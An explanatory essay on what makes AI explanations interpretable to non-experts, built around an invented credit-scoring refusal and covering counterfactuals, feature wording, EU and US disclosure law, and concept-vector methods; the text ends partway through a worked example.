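# Explanations in the User's Own Terms: Defining and Measuring Interpretability for Non-Experts

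## The definition: simple enough, and in the user's words

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how an AI system arrives at its results. It matters most for systems that learn from data, because no programmer wrote their rules and few people could read them. Lenders, courts, hospitals and employers still use these systems, and the people affected usually know nothing about machine learning.

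*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), a survey of methods for explaining neural networks and other opaque models, gives a widely used definition of interpretability. Under this definition, an interpretable system produces descriptions of itself that are "simple enough for a person to understand" and that use "a vocabulary that is meaningful to the user". The first condition concerns how many things a reader has to keep in mind and how they fit together. The second concerns whether the reader knows what those things are.

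Gilpin and colleagues add that success depends on the "cognition, knowledge, and biases of the user". Whether a system is interpretable therefore depends on the person trying to understand it. The hardest person to write for is often the non-expert user, someone who uses an AI system or is affected by it but has no training in machine learning. Such a person may still be an expert in another field, such as a doctor or a loan officer.

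### An invented loan refusal

A small fictional case makes the definition easier to work with. A bank's credit model gives every applicant 60 points to begin with. It then adds or subtracts points for each feature, meaning each input to the model, and approves anyone who finishes on 50 or more. One applicant's result looks like this:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 60 |
| Card use at 85% of the limit | −18 |
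| Three recent credit applications | −9 |
| Two late payments | −8 |
| A nine-year-old account | +5 |
| Income | +2 |
| **Final score** | **32** |

The bank refuses the loan. The applicant loses 0.6 points for each percentage point of card use above 55%, so card use of 85% means a loss of 30 × 0.6 = 18 points.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) calls models of this form generalized additive models. The prediction is a baseline plus a separate function of each feature, F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, and a reader can inspect each function on its own. For card use, the function is flat up to 55% and slopes down after that. This separation makes the example useful for teaching, but most modern systems can't be split up so cleanly, so the example makes the methods look a little better than they are.

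The bank could explain the refusal in at least three ways. The table is a feature-importance explanation, a list of how much each feature raised or lowered one prediction. The numbers here are exact because the model adds them up. With a neural network, an analyst has to estimate them. LIME, a method Gilpin and colleagues describe, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model approximates the real one only for inputs close to the original.

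A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the result. For this applicant, it could read, "With your card use at 55% of the limit, we would have approved the loan." At 55%, the 18-point penalty disappears and her score rises to 50. Card use is the only one of the three penalties whose removal would change the result. Even with no penalty for late payments or recent applications, she would score 49 and still be refused.

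The bank could also write an if-then rule: if an applicant uses more than 55% of the card limit, has made three or more recent applications and has two or more late payments, then refuse. (A list of separate rules like this is a decision set.) The rule gives the right answer for this applicant and for anyone whose account and income add 7 points or fewer. It can be wrong for others. Someone with 56% card use, three recent applications and two late payments, whose account and income added 8 points, would score 50.4 and get the loan.

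### How each condition fails alone

Suppose the letter to the applicant said only "Revolving utilisation exceeds tolerance." That is simple, with four words and one idea, but it is useless to a reader who does not know that revolving utilisation is the share of a card limit in use. Now suppose the bank's model had four hundred features and the letter listed the points for each one in everyday English. The reader could understand every line but not the letter as a whole. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme example of a rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and", which can be well defined but which no human can process.

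The type of model does not determine whether it is interpretable either. Engineers often call rule lists and decision trees interpretable by nature, but Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019), in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, quote Zachary Lipton's objection that a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Mumuni and Mumuni point out that the interpretability of a linear model depends as much on whether its inputs are meaningful as on its size. In image classification the inputs are pixels, and a person can learn nothing from the weight on a single pixel, however simple the arithmetic.

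Some experimental evidence supports keeping the conditions apart. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed each of 1,250 people in the United States a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants studied the feed, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers had sorted the algorithms beforehand by three criteria: whether the algorithm's concept comes readily to mind, whether it holds together as a single idea, and whether people and the algorithm apply it in the same way.

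People predicted an algorithm's behavior correctly 85% of the time when it met all three criteria and 54% of the time when it missed at least one. The two groups did not overlap, with accuracy of at least 79.6% for each of the five algorithms that met every criterion and at most 61.6% for each of the other twenty. Meeting only one or two criteria had no detectable benefit. Computational simplicity did not help by itself either. People did well with a deep-learning model that ranked posts by severe toxicity, but were close to chance with a program that only counted first-person pronouns.

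One algorithm clearly failed only the single-idea criterion, which is close to Gilpin and colleagues' simplicity condition. It used only likes, retweets and toxicity, all familiar notions, but reversed its formula depending on how toxic the post was, and people could hardly predict it. The pronoun counter is weaker evidence for requiring the user's vocabulary, because everyone who has been to school knows what "I" and "we" are. Participants saw only the algorithm's behaviour and failed because the idea of counting pronouns never occurred to them. A single sentence of explanation would probably have fixed that. An algorithm that ranked posts by how "caring" they were is a better parallel to a failure of vocabulary. People know the word, but the model's scores did not match what they meant by it, and prediction again stayed near chance. Barbiero and colleagues formalise the requirement that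 scores match the user's meaning: if a model uses a word from the user's vocabulary, any change that makes the word apply more strongly in the user's eyes must also raise the model's score for it.

The two conditions are also not fully independent, because how simple a description is depends on what the reader knows. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, note that people organise separate pieces of information into larger units, and that experience determines which units they have. A clinician may group autism and ADHD as developmental conditions, while another reader has to remember two unrelated items. In a legal example from Popowski and colleagues, "content allowable under federal hate speech laws" may be a single idea for a First Amendment specialist but a complicated one for everyone else.

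Biases complicate things further. Silva and colleagues report earlier findings that people favour simpler explanations over more likely ones, and that usefulness and relevance sway them more than the probability that the cited cause is true. An applicant might well prefer a letter that mentions only her card to one that mentions everything, but her preference would be poor evidence that the shorter letter was the better account. Even without these biases, two people may take different meanings from the same display. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for relating explanation methods to one another, starts from the idea that this happens because people read a display through their own mental models. The applicant could read "A nine-year-old account, +5" as a reward for loyalty to the bank, while a loan officer would see a long credit history.

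### Completeness, and why interpretability is not enough

Another letter might say, "We refused the loan because your income is too low." This is simple and uses only familiar words, but it is false, since income added 2 points. Read literally, the definition still accepts this letter because it meets both conditions.

Gilpin and colleagues have a second standard for that, completeness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the way the system operates. An explanation is more complete when it lets a reader anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. The table of points is fairly incomplete because it covers only one applicant on one day. Adding the sentence about 0.6 points per percentage point lets the applicant work out new cases herself. At 70% card use, she would lose 9 points instead of 18 and score 41, which is still short. The whole scoring formula would let her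 anticipate every decision the model could make.

A list of every operation and parameter in a computer program is a complete explanation of it. For ResNet, a well-known image classifier, that list would include roughly 50 million learned parameters and 10 billion arithmetic operations for a single picture, and nobody could learn much from reading it.

The same problem arose in a credit case that the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025 and summarised in a press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how the system used them. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is not a "sufficiently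 concise and intelligible" explanation. The Court thought it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment does not require one in every case.

Gilpin and colleagues set a higher standard for *explainability* than for interpretability. An explainable system can summarise the reasons for its behaviour in terms people understand, and its account is complete enough to answer relevant questions, defend a decision and withstand an audit. They treat explainable models as a subset of interpretable ones. It is difficult to make an account both understandable and complete, because the most accurate descriptions tend to be the hardest to read.

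### Other definitions

Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed a shorter definition a year earlier. Starting from a dictionary definition, they defined interpretability as a system's ability to explain or present things "in understandable terms to a human". The two definitions are similar, and writers mix them up. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) credits Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording to Gilpin and colleagues, then gives the conditions Gilpin and colleagues actually set a few lines later. The mistake hardly matters for theory, but it matters to someone writing a letter, because "understandable" covers two different faults. A writer who learns that applicants cannot understand the letter does not yet know whether to shorten it or reword it.

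Beyond these two, usage is loose. Mumuni and Mumuni treat interpretability and explainability as interchangeable, and say that this is common practice. Practitioners in industry and academia interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) did not agree on the distinction. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopts explainability as its umbrella term. Its definition shares one feature with Gilpin and colleagues', a reference to "a given human audience". The account in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) is mostly the simplicity condition. It ties interpretability to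 a user's ability to compute, approximate or describe a model, and compares it to description length.

A few recent papers try to define the informal idea mathematically. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) begins with a translation between the model's terms and the user's. An applicant's data can then lead to a verdict in two ways. The user can translate the data into her own terms ("card nearly full") and predict the verdict from her mental picture of the model. Or the model can process the raw data and somebody can translate its output ("32" becomes "refused"). The user can predict the model if both ways always give the same verdict. In symbols, T(f(x)) = g(t(x)), where f is the model, g is the user's mental picture of it, t translates the inputs, and T translates the outputs. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) shows that verifying this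 condition directly is computationally intractable.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, doubt that anyone can measure interpretability directly. They call it a latent property, observable only through its causes and effects. A designer can change the causes, such as the number of features, the model's complexity, how much of its workings people see, or the screen layout. A researcher can observe the effects, such as how well people predict what the model will do, how readily they follow it, and whether they can find its errors. What counts as interpretable should then depend on what users do, not on the model builder's intuitions.

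These effects are hard to capture in a single score because they may not change together. In the team's experiments on apartment prices, people who saw a transparent model with few features predicted its output better, but were no more inclined to follow it when doing so would have helped them.

Barbiero and colleagues take nearly the opposite line. They treat interpretability as a set of constraints on the model, based on a designer's written description of a user's vocabulary and the limits of that user's reasoning. A computer can then calculate how much a model violates those constraints. The disagreement is narrower than it seems, because this calculation applies to an idealised user with a fixed vocabulary. Of the two approaches, only Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' could show whether the loan applicant resembles that user.

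### Three levels of evaluation

If we judge interpretability by what people do, it matters who they are and what task they are doing. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels that differ in realism and cost.

Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the system's help, or students use a homework-hint tool and then take a test. For the bank, it would mean sending explanations to applicants it has refused and checking whether they spot mistakes in their records or succeed when they next apply. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to include human-written explanations as a baseline, which here would be a letter from an experienced loan officer. This level tests what the bank cares about, but it is slow and expensive, and it needs the cooperation of busy people.

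Human-grounded evaluation keeps real people but simplifies the task. The bank could recruit volunteers who have never applied to it and show them made-up applicants. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest several exercises. In forward simulation, a volunteer reads an explanation and an applicant's details, then predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the volunteer also sees the output and says what would have to change to reverse it. In the simplest exercise, volunteers see two explanations and pick the better one, but this records a preference and may be weak evidence of understanding.

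Forward simulation needs a comparison group, because many people would correctly guess, without any explanation, that a bank turns down someone with a maxed-out credit card and a string of late payments. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, accounts for this by measuring an explanation's usefulness as the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it. If volunteers got 80% right with the bank's letter and 70% without, the letter would have improved their accuracy by 10 percentage points.

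Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. A researcher scores the explanation on a proxy, a formal property that is easier to measure than the outcome of interest, such as the number of features in the bank's letter or the number of rules in a decision set. This is quick and cheap, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it useful when a method is still immature, when experiments on people would be unethical, or when earlier human studies have already validated the type of model. The last case matters most, because counting features is informative only if someone has shown that fewer features help readers. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it an open problem which proxies suit which real applications.

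In the meantime, they advise that a claim should match the level of its evidence. A bank that has cut its letter from twelve features to five may claim that the letter is shorter, but it would have to test the letter on people before claiming that applicants understand it.

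## Deciding who the explanation is for and what it must tell them

Before the bank can test its letter, it has to decide who the readers are and what they should know after reading it. Calling the letter "understandable" doesn't specify either. A credit analyst would understand the table of points in a few seconds, but an applicant might follow every row and still not know whether to apply again in the spring.

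Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, argue that intelligibility has no value of its own. They use the word for everything people can know or infer about a system, so it covers both interpretability and explainability. They dispute a simple argument that intelligibility is dispensable if accuracy is what counts. The argument is that the intelligible models in a large class M form a subset I, usually a much smaller one, so the best model in I can never be more accurate than the best model in M and will often be less accurate.

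They reply that accuracy is only one goal among many, and has no value of its own either. Someone who wants only accurate predictions has no reason to object to a black box. An applicant who was refused a loan wants the loan, or wants a mistake corrected, and the model's accuracy gets her neither.

### Engineers, users and the people affected

Zhou and Danks sort people by what they are trying to do. Engineers build, repair or adapt the system. Users apply it for their own purposes, often at work. "Affectees" are people whom the system's results help or hinder, though they do not operate it. At the bank, these are the model's developers, the loan officer and the applicant. Because the groups depend on goals rather than job titles, a loan officer who applies for a loan is an affectee during the application, and an applicant who wants to know how the model works inside has an engineer's goal.

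The applicant controls, at most, the data that go into the model. She therefore needs to know how different data would have changed the result. Zhou and Danks call this difference-making intelligibility, and it doesn't require an account of the model's inner workings. For example, a program that computes x² − y² may square both numbers and subtract, or it may multiply (x − y) by (x + y). Someone who supplies x and y gets the same answer either way and doesn't need to know which method the programmer chose.

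The loan officer needs to know what the score is for and when to distrust it, including whether a score of 32 estimates the chance of missed payments and whether anyone checked the model on people with no credit history. The design documents should answer most of this. The developers need far more, including the architecture, the training data and the parameter values, to find and repair faults. Zhou and Danks judged in 2020 that deep neural networks almost never allow this kind of understanding. Only this kind requires a company to disclose its confidential methods, so trade secrecy is a weak reason for telling an applicant nothing.

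Zhou and Danks describe the applicant's needs a little too narrowly, though. An applicant who suspects discrimination wants to know whether the bank should be using an input at all, rather than which input to change. Difference-making information partly helps her, since it would show whether a different postcode would have changed the result, and Zhou and Danks mention that it can expose bias. But whether the bank has a good reason to use postcodes is a question about the system's purpose, which they treat as the user's concern.

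*Explaining Explanations to Society* (Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, 2019) divides the audience more crudely, into people inside and outside the field of AI. Insiders want to debug a system and check that it is reliable. After a self-driving car hits someone, outsiders such as the police, the insurers and the injured person want to know why it happened and who is accountable.

In one of their examples, a classifier predicted breast cancer accurately from scans but had learned to rely on the scanner's resolution. An engineer needs to discover this to repair the training data, but a patient needs to know whether to believe the diagnosis. She can't learn that from a technically faithful account of image resolution unless someone adds what it means for her.

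Gilpin and colleagues reduce the public's questions about any automated decision to why this output happened and how it could have been different. They found that the explanation methods then available for deep neural networks answered neither question properly. Methods that trace how inputs relate to outputs can show why a particular input led to a particular output, but not how to change the output. Others show what information a network's layers or neurons contain, but not why it matters to the result. Networks that generate their own explanations come closest to answering "why", but those explanations may not match what the network did.

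Zhou and Danks are much more optimistic. They consider difference-making information fairly easy to provide, even for deep networks, because anyone with access to the model can run test queries. They seem right on this narrow point. To find out whether card use of 55% would have got the applicant her loan, the bank only has to change that number and run the model again.

Running the model again does not show which changes would be useful to a refused loan applicant. Gilpin and colleagues note that such an applicant might later earn another $1,000 a month but could not change her gender, her ethnicity or when she applied. A search for the smallest change could return any of these. Somebody at the bank has to tell the software which ones to exclude, which requires knowledge of applicants rather than of the model.

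### Four questions about one refusal

The two public questions split further once a real person asks them. The applicant in the worked example might ask any of the following.

| Her question | What answers it | Answer in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me? | The main reasons, with the pass mark | She scored 32 and needed 50. Card use, recent applications and late payments cost her 35 points. |
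| What mattered most? | A feature-importance explanation | Card use, which accounts for 18 of the 35 lost points |
| What can I change? | A counterfactual explanation, limited to things she controls | With card use at 55%, the bank would have approved the loan. |
| Is this true of everyone? | A decision set or formula that covers the whole model | Every applicant loses 0.6 points for each percentage point of card use above 55%. |

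An accurate answer to one of these questions can be a bad answer to another. The counterfactual never mentions late payments, so it can't tell her what mattered most. The feature-importance table shows that card use cost her 18 points but not how far she would have to bring it down. The if-then rule from the first section may be the worst offender, because a reader could easily conclude that putting any one of its three conditions right would be enough. Removing the late payments would raise her score only to 40. (Readers often answer questions that an explanation cannot settle, and a good test has to check for it.)

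"What can I change?" also has more than one correct answer. She could have reached 50 with card use at 70% and no recent applications, since each of those changes is worth 9 points. That may suit her better than paying the card down to 55%, because recent applications stop being recent if she waits. The model's output doesn't determine which routes the letter should include. The bank could list both, which would make the letter longer, or only the one that most applicants would find easier.

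Zhou and Danks note in a footnote that an input can make a difference to the model without making a difference in the world. A symptom may change a medical system's diagnosis, but treating the symptom won't cure the disease. Similarly, if the applicant's card company raised her limit by a little over half, her card use would fall from 85% to 55% and the model would approve her, though she would owe as much as before. The counterfactual describes what would have changed the decision, so the letter shouldn't present it as advice on becoming a safer borrower.

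### The gist and the detail

Even with the question fixed, the bank has to decide how precisely to answer it. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), approaches this through fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of memory and judgment. According to the theory, people store several versions of a piece of information at the same time. The verbatim version keeps the exact words or numbers, while a gist keeps the meaning in a simpler form, such as a category ("some" or "none") or a ranking ("more" or "less"). When people make a decision, they prefer to rely on the least precise version that still makes a meaningful distinction.

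Broniatowski gives the example of a refused rental application. An account of the mechanism would give the statistical model's coefficients, put the applicant's data into the equation and show that the result falls below the threshold. The gist is that the applicant has no rental history. An applicant who has some idea why landlords care about rental histories can understand this without knowing statistics, and it suggests what to do next. Broniatowski calls the gist an interpretation and the account of the mechanism an explanation, and treats interpretability and explainability as separate requirements. In the 2018 survey, by contrast, explainable models are a subset of interpretable ones.

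A gist connects a number to things people care about, rather than just rounding it. In a medical example, a system estimates a 5–10% chance that a patient's infection is bacterial and recommends against antibiotics. The detailed account lists the symptoms, multiplies each by its coefficient and adds them up. For patients and doctors, the gist is that antibiotics almost certainly won't help, could have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by encouraging resistance.

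The gist also adds a judgment to the number, that a 5–10% chance is next to nothing. Broniatowski accepts that an experienced doctor might prescribe anyway, because it is better to be safe than sorry. The writer of the gist decides where "hardly any" stops and "some" begins, and a reader who sees only the gist has no basis for disagreeing. This seems a good reason to keep that number in the text, even if few people will remember it.

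People vary in how much detail they want. Those who are good with numbers can make more use of precise figures, and some people enjoy mental effort more than others. But in their own field, experts tend to rely on gists more than novices do. Engineers at NASA, for instance, sort decisions about cargo launches into "costly" and "costless". A loan officer with twenty years' experience might therefore want a shorter summary than a trainee. Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of interpretability can suit everybody, though one might be possible for a particular audience whose mix of skills and traits is known.

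The theory rests on a long series of experiments, many about medical choices and risk. Broniatowski also cites studies in which displays that emphasised the gist increased trust, confidence and understanding. The bank wants only understanding, and the evidence on explanations of machine-learning systems was still preliminary when he wrote. The theory supports putting the gist first more strongly than it supports leaving out the detail.

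The loan letter shows why the detail can matter. Its gist is "You are using too much of your card limit." An applicant who acted on this alone might bring her card use down to 70%, apply again and be refused again, because 70% is still too high. Broniatowski's rule is that an interpretable system should provide no more detail than a person needs for a consequential decision. This rule clearly allows the 55% figure but excludes the 60 points that everyone starts with, because nothing she could do depends on them.

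### What the law asks for

Two provisions of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bear on the letter. Article 12(1) requires companies to give people information about the use of their data in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language". Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right, for certain automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences for them.

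The Austrian mobile-phone case depended on what "meaningful" requires. The judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), shows how poor the original explanation was. The company had sent the customer a score and told her that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that referred the case, this information suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the profile used to refuse her the contract rated her as unable to afford it.

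The Vienna court had asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list contained the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data received the same value. The company was also to supply a list of scores covering the six months before and after her own, so that she could check all this. It would be hard to ask for a more complete disclosure, but it is far from clear that a mobile-phone customer could have used it.

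The Court of Justice began by comparing the word "meaningful" across the official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions are closer to "useful", the Romanian to "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish stress importance. The English word and its German equivalent can suggest both that the information is intelligible and that it has some value. The Court treated all these senses as complementary, so the information must be both valuable and possible to follow.

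According to the Court, the right to an explanation is meant to help people subject to a fully automated decision exercise their rights to give their point of view and contest the result. They can't do either properly unless they understand the reasons for the decision. A company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. The Court held that neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step is adequate, and that a system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it.

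The judgment even allows a national court to accept an explanation of how different data would have affected the result as sufficient, but the bank should be careful about reading this as permission to send only a counterfactual. Its sentence about 55% card use mentions just one of the five kinds of data that the model used. If one of the two late payments never happened, an applicant who reads only that sentence has no reason to look for the error. The opening words of Article 15(1) give her a separate right to see the data, but she has to know that there is something to check.

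The GDPR provisions in the Austrian case concern decisions that rest solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also covers decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, which would include a loan officer's own decision after looking at the score. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

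Applicants may not yet be able to use this right. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, Sozialministerium (2025), gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, partly because technical standards were late. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing people's creditworthiness.

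Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places it in Chapter IX, and the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, sets no separate date for that chapter. Read literally, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. A bank could argue that its credit model will not legally be high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which includes credit scoring. The wording allows both arguments, but a bank whose decisions are fully automated must explain them under the GDPR either way.

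In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns someone down to disclose the "principal reasons". In the wording that Broniatowski quotes, the lender must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The false letter about low income would fail this requirement. The counterfactual would probably fail too if the bank sent it alone, because it omits recent applications and late payments, which account for 17 of the 35 lost points. "Revolving utilisation exceeds tolerance" accurately describes a real factor, but an applicant may not know what that factor is.

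None of these rules includes a test of understanding. Article 86 and the two requirements of Regulation B describe what the notice must contain. Article 12(1) mostly describes the style of the text, although "intelligible" implies a reader. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, wants explanations under Article 86 to let people challenge decisions effectively, but that is a position on how to apply the article, not part of its wording.

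The Court of Justice comes closest, since it judges an explanation by what the person can understand and then do, but its judgment doesn't specify how many people should read the explanation, what to ask them, or how many should answer correctly. An official could check a letter for plain language without consulting applicants, perhaps with a readability formula, but someone would have to ask applicants to learn whether they could contest a refusal after reading the letter.

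### A specification for the loan letter

The letter is for an applicant whom the bank has just refused and who knows nothing about machine learning or credit scoring. It opens with the main reason for the refusal, which is that she is using too much of her card limit. It then gives the three things that counted against her, in order of weight, and lists the other data the model used so that she can check for mistakes. It states one change that would have led to approval, card use of 55% instead of 85%, and explains that this applies to the past decision and does not guarantee the next one. It also tells her how to correct an error and how to ask for a person to review the decision. The formula and the individual points go in the documents for the loan officer and the developers instead. After reading the letter, applicants should be able to name the three reasons, identify the most important,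 give the level of card use that would have led to approval, and recognise that removing the late payments alone would not have been enough.

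## Choosing words and concepts the user already has

The specification defines what the loan letter must tell the applicant but not how to word it. The developers have a name for everything in the model, but few of those names would help her. For a points-based model like this one, they mostly need to rename things and rebuild some of the inputs. A neural network is harder to explain because someone must first find out which human concepts, if any, match what happens inside it.

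### Readable, human-worded and understandable features

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that a model is only as interpretable as its features. They had worked on systems for child-welfare workers, teachers, security analysts, heart-surgery clinicians and satellite operators, and confusion about the features caused problems in every case. They also reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found that only 30 defined the term. Seven of those definitions required only that a person had chosen or engineered the feature, or that it resembled one a person would choose.

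Their account distinguishes three properties of features. A readable feature uses words the reader knows instead of unfamiliar codes. A human-worded feature is phrased the way the reader would naturally say it. An understandable feature refers to something in the real world that the reader can reason about.

Zytek and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts a car's top speed. An input called "x12" isn't readable. "Color is blue: true" is readable, but people don't talk like that. "Normalized horsepower" is worded well enough, but drivers have no feel for horsepower that a developer has rescaled to suit the model. Plain "horsepower" has all three properties. "Color" does too, but it would puzzle a reader who saw it in an explanation of speed, because a car's color doesn't affect how fast it goes. They therefore add another property, calling a feature meaningful if users have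 reason to believe it is related to the result.

### What confused the child-welfare screeners

Part of this scheme came from an earlier project, *Sibyl*, in which Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A team of screeners spends five to ten minutes on a typical case. The county was introducing a model that estimated how likely a child was to be removed from home within two years and turned the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. The model was a linear regression, which engineers often call interpretable by nature, but it had 461 features.

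The researchers built a tool, also called Sibyl, whose main screen listed how much each feature had raised or lowered the score. They tested it first with 12 data scientists and social scientists with no screening experience, then with 13 screeners. Participants read seven case descriptions with made-up data, decided whether to investigate each one, and commented on the tool.

Some of the confusion arose because the tool listed more than 400 features, many with almost no weight, so the researchers cut the default list to ten. Overlapping features also caused confusion. The model included a child's age both as a number and as a set of yes-or-no features, one for each age band, so a band could matter a great deal while the age itself seemed not to. On the screen for testing changes, a user could change the age but leave the child in the old band. The researchers merged these features and added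 up their contributions.

Participants also had trouble with "true" and "false". "Child has siblings: false" became "child does not have siblings", which means the same thing and is easier to read.

Rewording couldn't fix every confusing explanation. The tool showed that missing birth dates for both parents had significantly lowered a child's risk, and one participant could not imagine how that protected anyone. The statement was clear, but it didn't give a believable link between the missing dates and the lower risk. Perhaps the agency holds fewer records on families it has seldom dealt with, but the tool gave no such reason, and a writer who doesn't know the reason can't supply it through better wording.

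The screeners preferred "risk and protective factors" because they already listed the two side by side and spent much of each discussion weighing them against each other. In machine learning, a "positive contribution" is one that raises the prediction, so the developers' terms would have misled the screeners by making a higher risk of harm to a child sound good. Sibyl used the screeners' labels and two-column layout, and called its inputs "factors" instead of "features".

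Screeners marked the list of factors as helpful in 91.8% of their 73 case analyses. They marked the screen for trying out changes as helpful in 16.4%, and never marked the screen that ranked factors by their general importance to the model. These figures reflect the screeners' opinions. The researchers did not measure whether anyone made better decisions, and they did not compare the old wording with the new. The study is therefore better evidence about what confuses people than about how to reduce that confusion.

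The scientists reported relying on the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One scientist did not understand a case description at all and relied entirely on the score. The scientists' lack of experience would explain much of this gap whatever the wording, but a vocabulary chosen for screeners may not work for anyone else.

### Rewriting the loan features

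Developers routinely change data in ways that help a model and hurt a reader. They rescale numbers, or split one category into several yes-or-no inputs. In their 2022 paper, Zytek and colleagues recommend undoing these changes before showing the features to anyone. For the loan applicant, the result might look like this:

| Input in the code | What a loan officer could read | Wording for the letter |
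|---|---|---|
| util_rev = 0.85 | Revolving utilisation: 85% | You were using 85% of your card limit. |
| inq_6m = 3 | Credit inquiries in six months: 3 | You applied for credit three times in the past six months. |
| dlq_30 = 2 | Delinquencies over 30 days: 2 | You made two payments more than 30 days late. |
| old_tl = 108 | Oldest trade line: 108 months | Your oldest credit account, with any lender, is nine years old. |
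| inc_z = 0.4 | Standardised income: 0.4 | You told us that you earn 31,000 a year. |

Someone who works in lending can read the middle column, so being readable guarantees little on its own. The right-hand column also defines two words that the original table left vague. "Recent" now means six months and "late" means more than 30 days, so the applicant can check both against her own records. The phrase "with any lender" keeps her from thinking that the old account counts because it shows loyalty to this bank. The income figure is back in the units she used on the form.

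"Applied for credit" may still need a short explanation. If the model counts a mobile-phone contract as credit, an applicant who remembers asking for one loan will think the bank has made a mistake.

Merging features can mislead readers about the effect of each one. Suppose the developers had stored late payments as two inputs, "any late payment" at −5 and "a second late payment" at −3. The letter should mention late payments once, with a total effect of −8. But a reader who saw only that total might assume that each late payment took off 4 points, although removing one would restore only 3.

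### Finding human concepts inside a network

Now suppose the bank replaces its points system with a neural network that reads two years of card transactions. Renaming the inputs no longer helps, because a single supermarket purchase explains very little about the result. The information worth giving the applicant is in the network's activations, the long lists of numbers it calculates on the way to a result. Matching those numbers with words the user already knows is called vocabulary alignment.

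One approach is to start with a model's numbers and look for a word that describes them. Silva and colleagues describe a test of this kind from research on systems that represent each word as a list of numbers. A researcher takes one position in the list, collects the five words that score highest on it, and adds a sixth that doesn't belong. People easily pick out "quickly" from a set that also contains "bathroom", "closet", "attic", "balcony" and "toilet", so that position clearly stands for parts of a house. In another system, the position on which "pear" scored highest had "action", "records" and "government" among its top words, so people are unlikely to find a name for it.

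The other approach is to start with a word and look for it in the network. Been Kim and colleagues published the best-known version, TCAV, in 2018. It uses concept activation vectors. The bank would apply it as follows.

1. A loan officer picks out accounts that show a familiar idea, such as "money runs out before payday", and others that do not.
2. An analyst runs all of them through the network and records the activations at one layer.
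3. A program fits a linear boundary between the two groups. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the accounts that show the idea.
4. For each refused applicant, the analyst calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's refusal score. The result is the share of applicants for whom it would.

Let *a* be an applicant's activations, *h*(*a*) the refusal score and *v* the concept vector. The analyst computes ∇*h*(*a*) · *v* for each applicant and counts the applicants for whom it is positive.

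As a simple example, suppose a layer has only two activations. Two accounts where money runs out have activations (3, 1) and (4, 2), and two where it lasts have (1, 2) and (2, 3). The line *a*₁ − *a*₂ = 0.5 separates the two pairs with the widest possible margin, so the concept's direction is (1, −1), which means more of the first activation and less of the second. The last column below is the first effect minus the second.

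| Refused applicant | Effect of first activation on refusal score | Effect of second activation | Effect in the concept's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
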